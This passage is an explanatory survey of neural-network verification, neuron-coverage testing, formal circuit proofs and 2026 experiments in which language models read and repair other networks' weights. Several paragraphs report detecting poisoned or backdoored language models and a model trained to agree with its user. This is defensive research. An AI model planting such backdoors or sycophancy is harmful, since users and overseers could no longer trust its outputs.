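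Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network, which sorts small images into ten classes, classifies 57 per cent of test images correctly. For 35 per cent of test images, its answer is correct and provably stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 2 steps, another network of the same design classifies 84 per cent correctly, and 66 per cent provably stay correct. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5 per cent of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, and 14 per cent for the worst network.

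Verifiers have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of its questions have known answers, including logic puzzles encoded much as in the NP-completeness proof. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The second-placed tool had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers eventually want a separate program to be able to check every claimed proof, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

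Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic. A proof of that kind would have approved the repaired clinical networks that failed in 16 bits.

### Proofs about explanations and circuits

Verifiers can also check explanations, such as a claim that a few inputs guarantee the decision. For an additive model, ranking the inputs is often enough to find such a set, but a neural network requires a new verification run for each candidate set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation by merging units that behave alike, while keeping track of the largest error that merging could cause. If the inputs guarantee the decision in the smaller network, they also guarantee it in the original. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, so the method restores some of the merged units and tries again.

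Circuits raise the same problem inside the network. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's output on a sample of inputs while they hold the rest of the network at fixed values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in a chosen region. A second check covers every value that the rest of the network could take for inputs in that region, because a circuit may work only with the fixed values the researchers chose.

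Finding the smallest circuit is harder than checking a given one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six parts that compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The network combines all six by XOR, so its output is always x2. Parts 1, 2 and 3 form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves part 1, which is correct alone. Parts 2 and 4 also form a correct circuit, and removing either or both breaks it, although it is twice the size of part 1. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop before it finds the smallest circuit.

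The number of checks depends on how small the circuit has to be. Adolfi and colleagues introduced a weak standard in 2025 that requires at least one remaining part to be indispensable. Under this standard, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so about ten may be enough for 1,000 parts. If every remaining part must be indispensable, the number can grow with the square of the size, reaching around a million for 1,000 parts. Each check may itself be an NP-complete problem on a network larger than the original.

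Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite Adolfi and colleagues, among others, for the general finding that explanations with guarantees are often hard to compute, and usually harder for more complex models. They also show that the difficulty depends on whether the explanation covers a single decision or the model's behaviour averaged over a fixed set of data. If the explanation must hold with a given probability, judged from that data, finding a set of inputs from which none can be dropped is NP-hard in the first case but takes polynomial time in the second.

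Hadad and colleagues respond to the hardness results by using existing verifiers and accepting weaker forms of minimality where the strongest would take too much computation. With α,β-CROWN, they found circuits with proofs in image networks that are standard in verification research. Circuits chosen by sampling often do just as well on the sampled inputs, but in their experiments extremely small changes to the input could make these circuits disagree with the network.

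Proving that outputs agree improves on sampling, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the six-part example, part 1 and the pair of parts 2 and 4 are both provably correct, but they describe different computations. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained XOR networks.

### Writing down what the network should do

A verifier needs the desired behaviour stated as an exact condition on inputs and outputs. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, on an almost exactly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. In that region the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The proof applies to every point in the region, but not to an intruder at 1,900 feet.

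Even engineers who can write such conditions may write the wrong ones. Property 2, which seemed sensible, required that a network never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when an intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. These turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and may keep advising a turn for a while after the danger has passed. The property did not match what people wanted. It is more dangerous to write a condition that a faulty network satisfies. If Nusrat and Nusrat had given a verifier the outdated cord rule, it could have approved a network that had learned that rule.

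A set of correct properties may also fail to cover the system's purpose, which is to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. The ten properties concern single advisories, but each advisory changes the next situation. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of aircraft movement to show that following the advice keeps aircraft apart, but they had not done this.

For language, even the input condition is difficult to write. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from the practical requirement that a chatbot admit to being a machine when a user asks. Its designers start with sentences that ask whether the chatbot is a machine, and produce variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for this task, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains all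 variants of a sentence. The verifier must then prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, labels every point in the box as such a question.

A verifier can often decide this precise property in seconds, but proving it is not enough to establish the requirement. Some points in the box correspond to no sentence, and others may correspond to sentences with a different meaning. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. The proof covers only the classifier, so it does not rule out errors in the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

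The output condition is simple here because the classifier has only two possible answers, whereas a chatbot's reply can be any text. The same set of questions includes requests for medical advice, and recognising a risky request is a yes-or-no decision that a verifier can handle. To verify the reply itself, someone would have to define exactly which texts are harmful advice for that patient, and a faster verifier would not help with that.

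## Driving networks and the attempt to activate every neuron in testing

A verifier can check the ACAS Xu networks because five numbers describe an approaching aircraft well enough. A driving network receives a camera image with thousands of pixels, and nobody can write "the road bends left behind a parked van" as a condition on those pixels. Testers therefore have to run examples, and they need a way to judge whether they have run enough.

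Programmers use code coverage tools to record which lines of a program their tests run, because tests can't reveal a mistake in a line they never reach. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails on one particular 32-bit number. Random inputs would hit that number about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a coverage report shows immediately that the faulty line has never run.

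Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because everything the network has learned is in its weights. The code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds, and nearly every input passes through all of that code. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks and reached 100 per cent code coverage on all of them. They proposed counting the units that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run.

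### How DeepXplore searches for errors

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

coverage = (number of units with activation above t on some test input) / (number of units)

With a threshold of 0.75, and each layer's activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 where necessary, the same ten inputs covered at most 33 per cent of the units in any network. They covered between 2.5 and 3.9 per cent in the steering networks.

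The 15 networks had a total of 132,057 units, about 95 per cent of them in the three networks that classify photographs. Each of five datasets had three networks. The datasets were handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps, with the last two used for detecting malware. The driving networks follow Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which takes one frame from a camera behind the windscreen and returns a steering angle.

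A tester normally needs to know the right answer for each input, which is expensive to find out. DeepXplore avoids this by comparing three networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one of them is probably wrong. The search starts from an input on which all three agree and changes it step by step to increase

Σ Fᵢ(x) − λ₁·Fⱼ(x) + λ₂·fₙ(x)

Here j is one network, picked at random, and the sum runs over the others. Each F is a network's confidence in the answer that all the networks gave at first, and fₙ is the activation of a unit that no test has activated yet. Increasing the total pushes network j away from the agreed answer, keeps the others on it and activates a new unit. The two λs set the balance between these aims. Because the tester has the weights, they can use gradients to find which way to change each pixel. Further rules keep the images realistic.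 For example, the search can be limited to making the whole frame lighter or darker, or to adding small black patches that look like dirt on the lens.

DeepXplore started from 2,000 frames for each of three steering networks and found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 frames that made the networks disagree. In the best-known case, a network correctly steers left at a bend in a recorded frame, but steers right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The totals are a poor measure of how many separate faults there are because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny changes to one of these images would produce many more. The method also misses any error that all three networks share.

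It is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues tested this on the digit networks by running the search with and without the coverage term:

| run | coverage, without → with the term | disagreements found | average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

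The term raised coverage by about one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues think this is worthwhile because they take the larger changes to the images as a sign of more diverse tests. But the last column measures how much each image changed from its starting point, and a search can change images more without finding more kinds of fault. The PDF networks give another reason for doubt, because their ordinary test set already covered 100 per cent of the units, yet DeepXplore found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each of them.

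### Full coverage of a broken network

The nine-parameter XOR network shows how a test can reach full coverage and still miss a serious fault. On the input (1, 1), the activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so with a threshold of zero this one test covers both units. A broken copy with both outgoing weights set to zero outputs 0 for every input. Since 0 is the right answer for (1, 1), the copy passes the test with 100 per cent coverage, but on (0, 1) it outputs 0 instead of 1. Neuron coverage measures only whether a unit becomes active, not how later layers use the activation.

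A higher threshold would make full coverage harder to reach, but coverage would then depend on how the weights happen to be scaled. DeepXplore rescales the activations in each layer so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. In the tests (0, 1) and (1, 1), h1 is larger than h2, so with a threshold of 0.75 they cover only h1, or 50 per cent of the network. No test can cover h2, because it is never larger than h1. But if we multiply h2's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, h2 becomes 10 on (1, 1) while h1 stays at 2. The same two tests now cover 100 per cent of a network that computes the same function.

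This may help explain why reports differ so much on how hard it is to reach full coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every unit, and adds that some faulty behaviour had still not been found.

### Testing whether one unit affects the next

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, proposed stricter criteria. Three of the six researchers worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and they took their idea from a rule for aircraft software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if the car is moving and there is an obstacle or a red light. Four tests are enough:

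1. moving, obstacle, no red light: brake
2. moving, no obstacle, no red light: don't brake
3. moving, no obstacle, red light: brake
4. standing still, no obstacle, red light: don't brake

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, 2 and 3 only in the light, and 3 and 4 only in whether the car is moving.

For networks, Sun and colleagues replace conditions and decisions with pairs of units in neighbouring layers. In their first criterion, two inputs cover a pair if the earlier unit switches on or off between them, every other unit in its layer stays as it was, and the later unit switches too. Their three other criteria also consider changes in the size of an activation. (They allow groups of units in place of single ones.)

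To try the first criterion on the XOR network, we can treat an output above ½ as "yes" and count a unit as on if its activation is above zero.

| input | h1 | h2 | decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | off | no |
| (0, 1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 1) | on | on | no |

The first two inputs show that h1 can change the decision, and the last two show the same for h2. The copy with zero outgoing weights answers "no" every time, so these tests cover neither pair, and the tester also sees a wrong answer on (0, 1). But tests that meet the criterion can still miss faults. If a different copy has a weight of 0 instead of 1 from x1 to h1, its outputs on the three inputs are 0, 1 and −1. All three decisions are right and both pairs are covered, but the copy wrongly answers "no" on (1, 0).

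The stricter criteria also require much more work. Two neighbouring 1,000-unit layers contain 2,000 units but a million cross-layer pairs, and the tester needs two suitable inputs for each pair. For small and medium-sized networks, Sun and colleagues fix the on/off pattern in part of the network, which makes that part linear. They then use linear programming to find the smallest input change that produces the required switch. For large networks they use a gradient-based search, which can miss a suitable input even if one exists. Their criteria are meant to be stronger than neuron coverage, which a few training inputs can satisfy, but weaker than another criterion that is NP-hard to meet.

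### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore looks for disagreements and new activations at the same time, so its successes don't show that coverage finds faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the successes probably come from the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network go wrong. Such examples exist almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up, so a search for them will succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

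Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran the largest of the tests described here. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a penalty that pulls the activations in each layer towards their average, which activates more units. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks, including two steering networks that DeepXplore had also tested. They measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite.

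| quality | strongly positive correlation | negative correlation | results in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the altered images fool the network | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| the images look natural | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| the network's answers spread evenly over the possible outputs | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Higher coverage therefore usually came with no clear benefit, and often with worse tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they don't conclude that it is useless, and their evidence best supports this narrower claim. A penalty that forces units to become active can easily produce strange images, but a set of real road scenes with higher coverage could still be a better test than one with lower coverage. The study also counts successful adversarial attacks as defects, and these may have little in common with the mistakes a car makes in ordinary traffic.

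The two teams seem to count units differently. For a steering network of the same design, Harel-Canada and colleagues report 82,669 units, while Pei and colleagues report 1,560. The likely reason is that these networks apply each filter at many positions in the image, and a tester can count each filter either once or once per position.

Other researchers have also found little support for coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites one study that found no correlation between coverage criteria and a network's robustness, and another that found no evidence that the criteria help improve it. In driving perception, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020) calls the connection between high coverage and safety "elusive".

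Most defenders of the approach have responded by changing what they count. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, identify the parts of a network that matter most and judge a test set by how varied its inputs are with respect to those parts. Jin and colleagues add small random changes to inputs and use Shapley values to find the units most responsible for the resulting rise in error. They then search for inputs that activate as many of these units as possible. They report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as the best earlier methods, and about five times as many errors caused by corrupted training data. Both methods measure whether a unit affects the output, which plain neuron coverage does not. But the evidence for each comes from the team that proposed it, and the history of neuron coverage is a reason to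 wait for independent tests.

A more recent criterion, NLC, measures how strongly a layer's activations vary together over the test set, so it needs no threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews it.

### Coverage in language models

Nearly all this work concerns networks that process images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage criteria on transformer language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. These models are old by 2026 standards, but the researchers needed open weights. They also had to leave out criteria that take too much computation on networks with so many units.

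In their most useful comparison, Ren and colleagues added either inputs that cause errors or inputs with harmless noise to a test set. Both raised coverage, but the error-causing inputs raised it by only 0.32 per cent more. They conclude that most of the rise comes from the inputs being new. Without the noisy inputs, it would have been easy to take the rise as evidence that coverage detects errors.

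The criteria did better as a measure of variety. Coverage was a good guide to how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model, and to how many categories they came from in 30. Using coverage to steer test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, with a gain of 4.56 per cent according to the abstract and 3.35 per cent according to the introduction. A tester might use coverage to spot a repetitive test set, but would have to decide whether it is worth the computation, since simpler comparisons of the texts might show the same thing.

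### What defence test guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense published two guidebooks for its test teams in 2025, and neither relies on neuron coverage in its advice on opaque models. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* uses "coverage" to mean the range of conditions in which testers understand how the system behaves, including weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy action. The Department distinguishes this from code coverage and estimates that a system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions.

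The same guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means building recorders into an autonomous system to capture how it perceives, reasons and plans. Testers log the sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. If a vehicle fails to stop for a pedestrian, testers might find from the log that the camera was faulty, that the vision component missed the person, or that it detected the person but the planner chose the wrong action. Each fault needs a different repair, and testers can't tell them apart from the vehicle's movements alone.

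This kind of recording works best if the system has separate components with readable outputs. A network that turns pixels directly into a steering angle produces only activations in between, and testers would still have to interpret a log of them. The Department of Defense accepts that instrumentation may not make AI components understandable and that testers may need other tools. It also warns about the volume of data and says the method still lacks resources.

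The guidebooks' advice on opaque models doesn't ask testers to inspect individual weights. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a reason, which is that the parameters of such models have no natural interpretation. It suggests four kinds of diagnosis instead:

- finding out which parts of an input most influence the output
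- fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input
- checking that a known change to the input has the expected effect (metamorphic testing)
- monitoring the model in use, including its internal behaviour in some cases

The Department of Defense also suggests keeping diagnostic equipment in the finished system, despite the added weight, power and cooling, because retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably.

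Metamorphic testing could have caught the guardrail error that DeepXplore found, and much more simply. A slightly darker picture of the same bend should produce nearly the same steering angle, so a tester can darken each frame and compare the two angles. This requires only one network and no access to its activations.

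## GPT-6 Astra reading the raw weights of other networks

The US defence guidebooks don't ask testers to read individual weights, but a language model may get more out of them than a person can. On 2 November 2026 Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on experiments with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. They gave it the weights of other networks and asked what those networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. (The audit of the clinical networks borrowed this method.)

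Astra had much more help in some experiments than in others. The table follows the summary by Kundu, who repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5.

| task | help beyond the weights | result |
|---|---|---|
| name the game that each of four small networks plays | labels for the inputs | 4 of 4 |
| name the shape that each of three image generators draws | none | 3 of 3 |
| repair a network whose simulated car stalls at a ramp | none after a single reply | success in all 1,024 test runs |
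| write networks for three simple video games | rules and source code | better than networks trained for 100 million steps |
| name the language that three small text models learned, and find their copying parts | Python | language right 6 of 6 times, parts exact |
| pick the one of two language models that agrees with its user | Python | 0 of 4 |
| the same | attention patterns as well | 3 of 3 pairs |
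| write a network that plays Go | Python, 50 batches of games | beat an equally large network trained on 20 million games |
| improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Python, 50 rounds of trial runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Matthew Honnibal, a critic of the post, objects to describing all this as reading weights "natively". He counts only three experiments that used raw weights alone and says every experiment on a language model involved Python, according to Goworek and colleagues.

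### How a list of numbers gives away a game

The game networks take as input a board of 10 by 10 cells, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each first-layer weight therefore belongs to a known cell and a known kind of object. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if a cell is always empty, its weights stay at their small starting values. The large weights show where things appeared. In Breakout, the large weights for the player form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pong they form a column, and in Pac-Man they follow the corridors of a maze.

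People can see this too. The blogger Sean Goedecke used a few lines of code to plot the size of the weights leaving each cell, and the paddle's row and the maze are easy to recognise in such plots.

At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named all four games every time. When the weights were shuffled, both did no better than chance, so they were using the weights. The team then trained networks on games of its own. One network for Whac-A-Mole had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six.

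Astra mostly missed rules that don't show up as positions on the board. In this version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing "no action", but Astra inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, the goal is for a falling asteroid to hit a spaceship. Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and compared the game to Frogger. Astra did better in one of three attempts at a third game, where the player never leaves the middle row. The actions "up" and "down" still had strong weights, so Astra correctly inferred, with a stated confidence of 64 per cent, that they must fire shots.

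Kundu's networks play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, whose order doesn't correspond to positions on the screen. Given the weights, Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in four or five of five attempts each for Pong, Freeway and Breakout, and in none for Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest weights, then matched their addresses to published lists it remembered of what each byte stores. Only the first step involved reading the network. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no list that fitted them.

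### Local arithmetic plus priors

Ahmed concludes from his image networks that Claude's reading is better described as local arithmetic plus dataset priors, or expectations from datasets it already knows. His best evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Claude found this split in the output weights and named the dataset with 90 per cent confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped these four together, but it interpreted them in the usual order, reading output 2 as "bird" when it was now "airplane". All of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

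Claude used the running averages that some layers keep to work out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. At common settings, these averages move a tenth of the way towards the current value at each training step. After three steps, 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the starting value is left, so anyone who knows the starting value can estimate the number of steps. But Claude mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs.

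In Kundu's experiments, the same session often contained both a good reading of the weights and a bad guess. He removed the outer layers of three text models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English, and asked which language each had learned. Claude answered "English" all 15 times. Each time, it also found the model's copying head, an attention head that continues a repeated passage by looking up what followed it before. One set of matrices in an attention head determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it passes on. Multiplying the matrices of heads in different layers shows whether one head feeds another, without running the model. Claude and Astra both chose this method unprompted, although researchers had published it years earlier.

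None of this refutes the MIT results. Ahmed tested only Claude, mostly with single runs, and Astra got the language right in all six of its attempts. The two sets of text models also differed, so it is unclear whether Astra is better at reading weights or had an easier task.

### Two versions of one language model

The MIT researchers gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, one of which had been trained to agree with its user. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the agreeable model from the weights. It succeeded with all three pairs once it could write prompts and see the attention patterns, which show how much each attention head draws on each earlier word. A model that repeats the user's answer has to get that answer from the prompt, which is visible in the patterns.

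Kundu trained three pairs of models of his own, and Claude picked the right model from the weights in all six attempts, two on each pair. Claude had Python, and it also had the model's vocabulary and the numbers that represent each word, which Astra may have lacked. It calculated how strongly each attention head copies the labels A to D, and reasoned that a model trained to repeat suggestions would copy them more. Both attempts on each pair named the same head, so the result is closer to three successes than six. Guessing would get three out of three one time in eight.

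Kundu also checked Claude's explanations by testing, on 200 new prompts, whether the heads it had named drew on the user's suggestion much more in the agreeable model. All the heads Claude had named with the help of attention patterns met his standard, but none of those it had named from the weights did. Claude's claim from the weights was about copying strength, which this check can't confirm or rule out. Still, a tester relying on that claim would have had the correct verdict but an unconfirmed explanation for it.

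Astra's search for poisoned language models had a similar weakness. Goworek and colleagues trained one model to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra chose it over a clean model in 10 of 10 runs, because some rarely used tokens had clearly been trained in one model but not the other. Astra assumed these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the poison was added in a short extra round of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is weak evidence that it did better than chance. With small add-on files containing a backdoor, it was right in 30 of 64.

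### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million parameters, tended to repeat itself when it reasoned about mathematics. On the MATH-500 test, 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra had up to 50 rounds to examine the weights with Python and run the model on practice problems.

Astra traced the loops to one direction in the activations, a combination of values that layers 15 and 19 added to the model's running state. Each layer adds a weighted sum of columns of numbers. For example, completely removing the direction (1, 0) from a column (3, 4) would leave (0, 4), and that column could no longer move the state in that direction. Astra subtracted the looping direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Инк, a Russian business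 publication, reports that the session took about 20.3 hours.

| measure | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

About 60 per cent of the answers stopped hitting the limit, and accuracy rose by 40 percentage points. We would expect this if Qwen could already solve many of the problems but rarely finished an answer.

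Astra may not have found the cause of the loops. Kundu gave Claude the same model, and Claude reached 58.1 per cent in 50 rounds by changing only the output end. It altered the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and it scaled down all the scores from which the model picks its next token. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88 per cent of the time, and halving the scores reduces this to 73 per cent. More varied choices make it easier for the model to leave a loop. This scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 to about 21 per cent.

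Anyone who runs a model can get the same effect by raising the temperature, a standard setting, without inspecting the model's weights. One critic of the MIT post found that Astra's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Two quite different edits both stopped the loops, so a repair can work even if no one has identified where the fault began.

### Local faults and spread-out faults

The MIT researchers tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude did no better in Kundu's test. The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from any single local problem.

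Before the edits, the two models had almost the same score, but for different reasons. One mechanism was spoiling most of Qwen's answers, and weakening it let existing skills show. Gemma finished its answers but got them wrong, and fixing that would require adding many separate skills, which depend on weights throughout the model. A tester could have seen from Qwen's unfinished answers that it was the easier model to repair, without reading any weights. No successful edit for Gemma was found in the limited number of runs, but one may still exist.

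*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) states two conditions under which small edits fail. The first is entanglement, where the network also uses the faulty direction for something else. If healthy activations vary between 0 and 10 along that direction, replacing that part with a constant 5 destroys information. The same edit would lose nothing if the value were always 5. Yao proves an upper limit on the damage, which is zero when healthy activations don't vary along the direction.

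Second, the information may be missing, because an edit to one layer can only recombine what earlier layers supply. Suppose they supply just x1 and x2, and the network has to compute XOR. The best weighted sum of x1, x2 and a constant outputs ½ in all four cases, so no change to the output weights can repair the network, and an earlier layer has to learn something new.

Small edits to a model's weights can make it use an ability it already has. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit a small one so that it would give antonyms, capitals or translations without examples in the prompt. The unedited model scored almost zero without examples but 89 per cent with sixteen. Completed edits reached 88 to 93 per cent on average, about as good as fine-tuning, and Claude Fable 5.1 typically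 changed only 8,512 numbers. But when the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent after a small fine-tuning update and 89 per cent with examples in the prompt. The edits had tied the skill to one prompt format, so testing only that format would not have revealed the problem.

### WeightBench

The experiments so far differ too much to show which jobs language models do well. Marasini and colleagues built WeightBench, a set of 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters, to compare them. The agents can use Python for analysis, but the software meters every run of a network and flags attempts to train it. The score for a task is

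score = gain × e^(−2.23·D) × (1 − 0.1·u) × (1 − 0.1·c)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement achieved or, in a reading task, the accuracy. D is the loss on other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. A repair that achieves half the possible improvement and reduces other abilities by 10 per cent scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, minus small deductions for u and c.

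| type of task (number) | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading (10) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| repairing (13) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| writing from scratch (6) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| compressing without data (8) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

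Astra is not in the table. The best models read and write small networks well, but they are much worse at repairing a language model without damaging its other abilities. The scores for impossible edits are relevant to the contrast between Qwen and Gemma because these tasks require judging whether a skill is blocked or absent. GPT-6.1-sol did worse on them than the Claude models, which scored no better than guessing.

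Some of the low scores may be too low. The software gave zero to every flagged run, including 11 of Opus's 77, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. For half of the tasks, the solution used to show that the task was possible relied on information the agents didn't have. Each model also had only one or two attempts per task.

### Whether AI readers remove the human limit

The hopeful interpretation is that machines can now inspect weights that people can't. The strongest support comes from a test on a network that Astra wrote to play Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each translate the network into an ordinary program without running it. The work took four to six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, which few people could achieve.

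But this network, like the XOR example, was easy to explain because it followed a plan. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked as on/off switches, whereas training spreads a strategy over nearly all the weights. Astra was much worse at writing weights when no such plan was available. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 97 per cent for training.

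As with the clinical networks, size makes a network harder to read without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) summarises Liu and Yang's finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The game networks are larger still, but naming a game from its layout is much easier than working out what a network will do.

When Astra can use Python, it works more like a researcher than a reader of weights. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds by rotation, says Astra is best seen as doing "old school mechanistic interpretability research". Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times that Astra probably learned the skill from earlier human experiments. The newspaper notes that the repaired models are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

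The sceptical view that all this is pattern recognition and search explains the wrong class names and the invented triggers. It also fits a result by Salloum and Ali, reported in the tractor paper. They used Astra's published logs to design an optimisation program that doesn't use a language model, and the program beat Astra's repair of a language model with fewer trial runs. But recognition alone can't explain the six holes in Whac-A-Mole or the copying heads, which the models had to find in those particular weights.

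With AI readers, I think inspection is no longer limited by human patience. An agent can multiply thousands of matrices and test an idea on every attention head, which helps with models too large for a person to search. Someone still has to check the answers, and the AI's confidence is a poor guide to which ones need checking. In one of Kundu's tests, Claude was about 82 per cent confident in its wrong answers, at least as confident as it was in its right ones.

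### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Ahmed's relabelled outputs and the Turing Institute's new games both remove familiar clues, but a reader can still rely on the outer layers. A stricter test would use pairs of networks with identical first and last layers. Only the middle layers would be trained, so that each network in a pair follows a different rule, and neither rule would resemble a known task. The reader would see one network per session, without running it, and write an explanation of at most 200 words. A second model, which never sees the weights, would use the explanation to predict yes-or-no outputs for new inputs on which the two networks disagree.

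A reader that relies only on the outer layers and on familiar tasks has the same evidence about both networks, so on average its explanations will lead to the same predictions for both. Each prediction is then right for one network and wrong for the other, so the score is 50 per cent. A score well above that would show that the reader had used the middle layer. The word limit prevents a reader with Python from submitting the whole calculation as its explanation.

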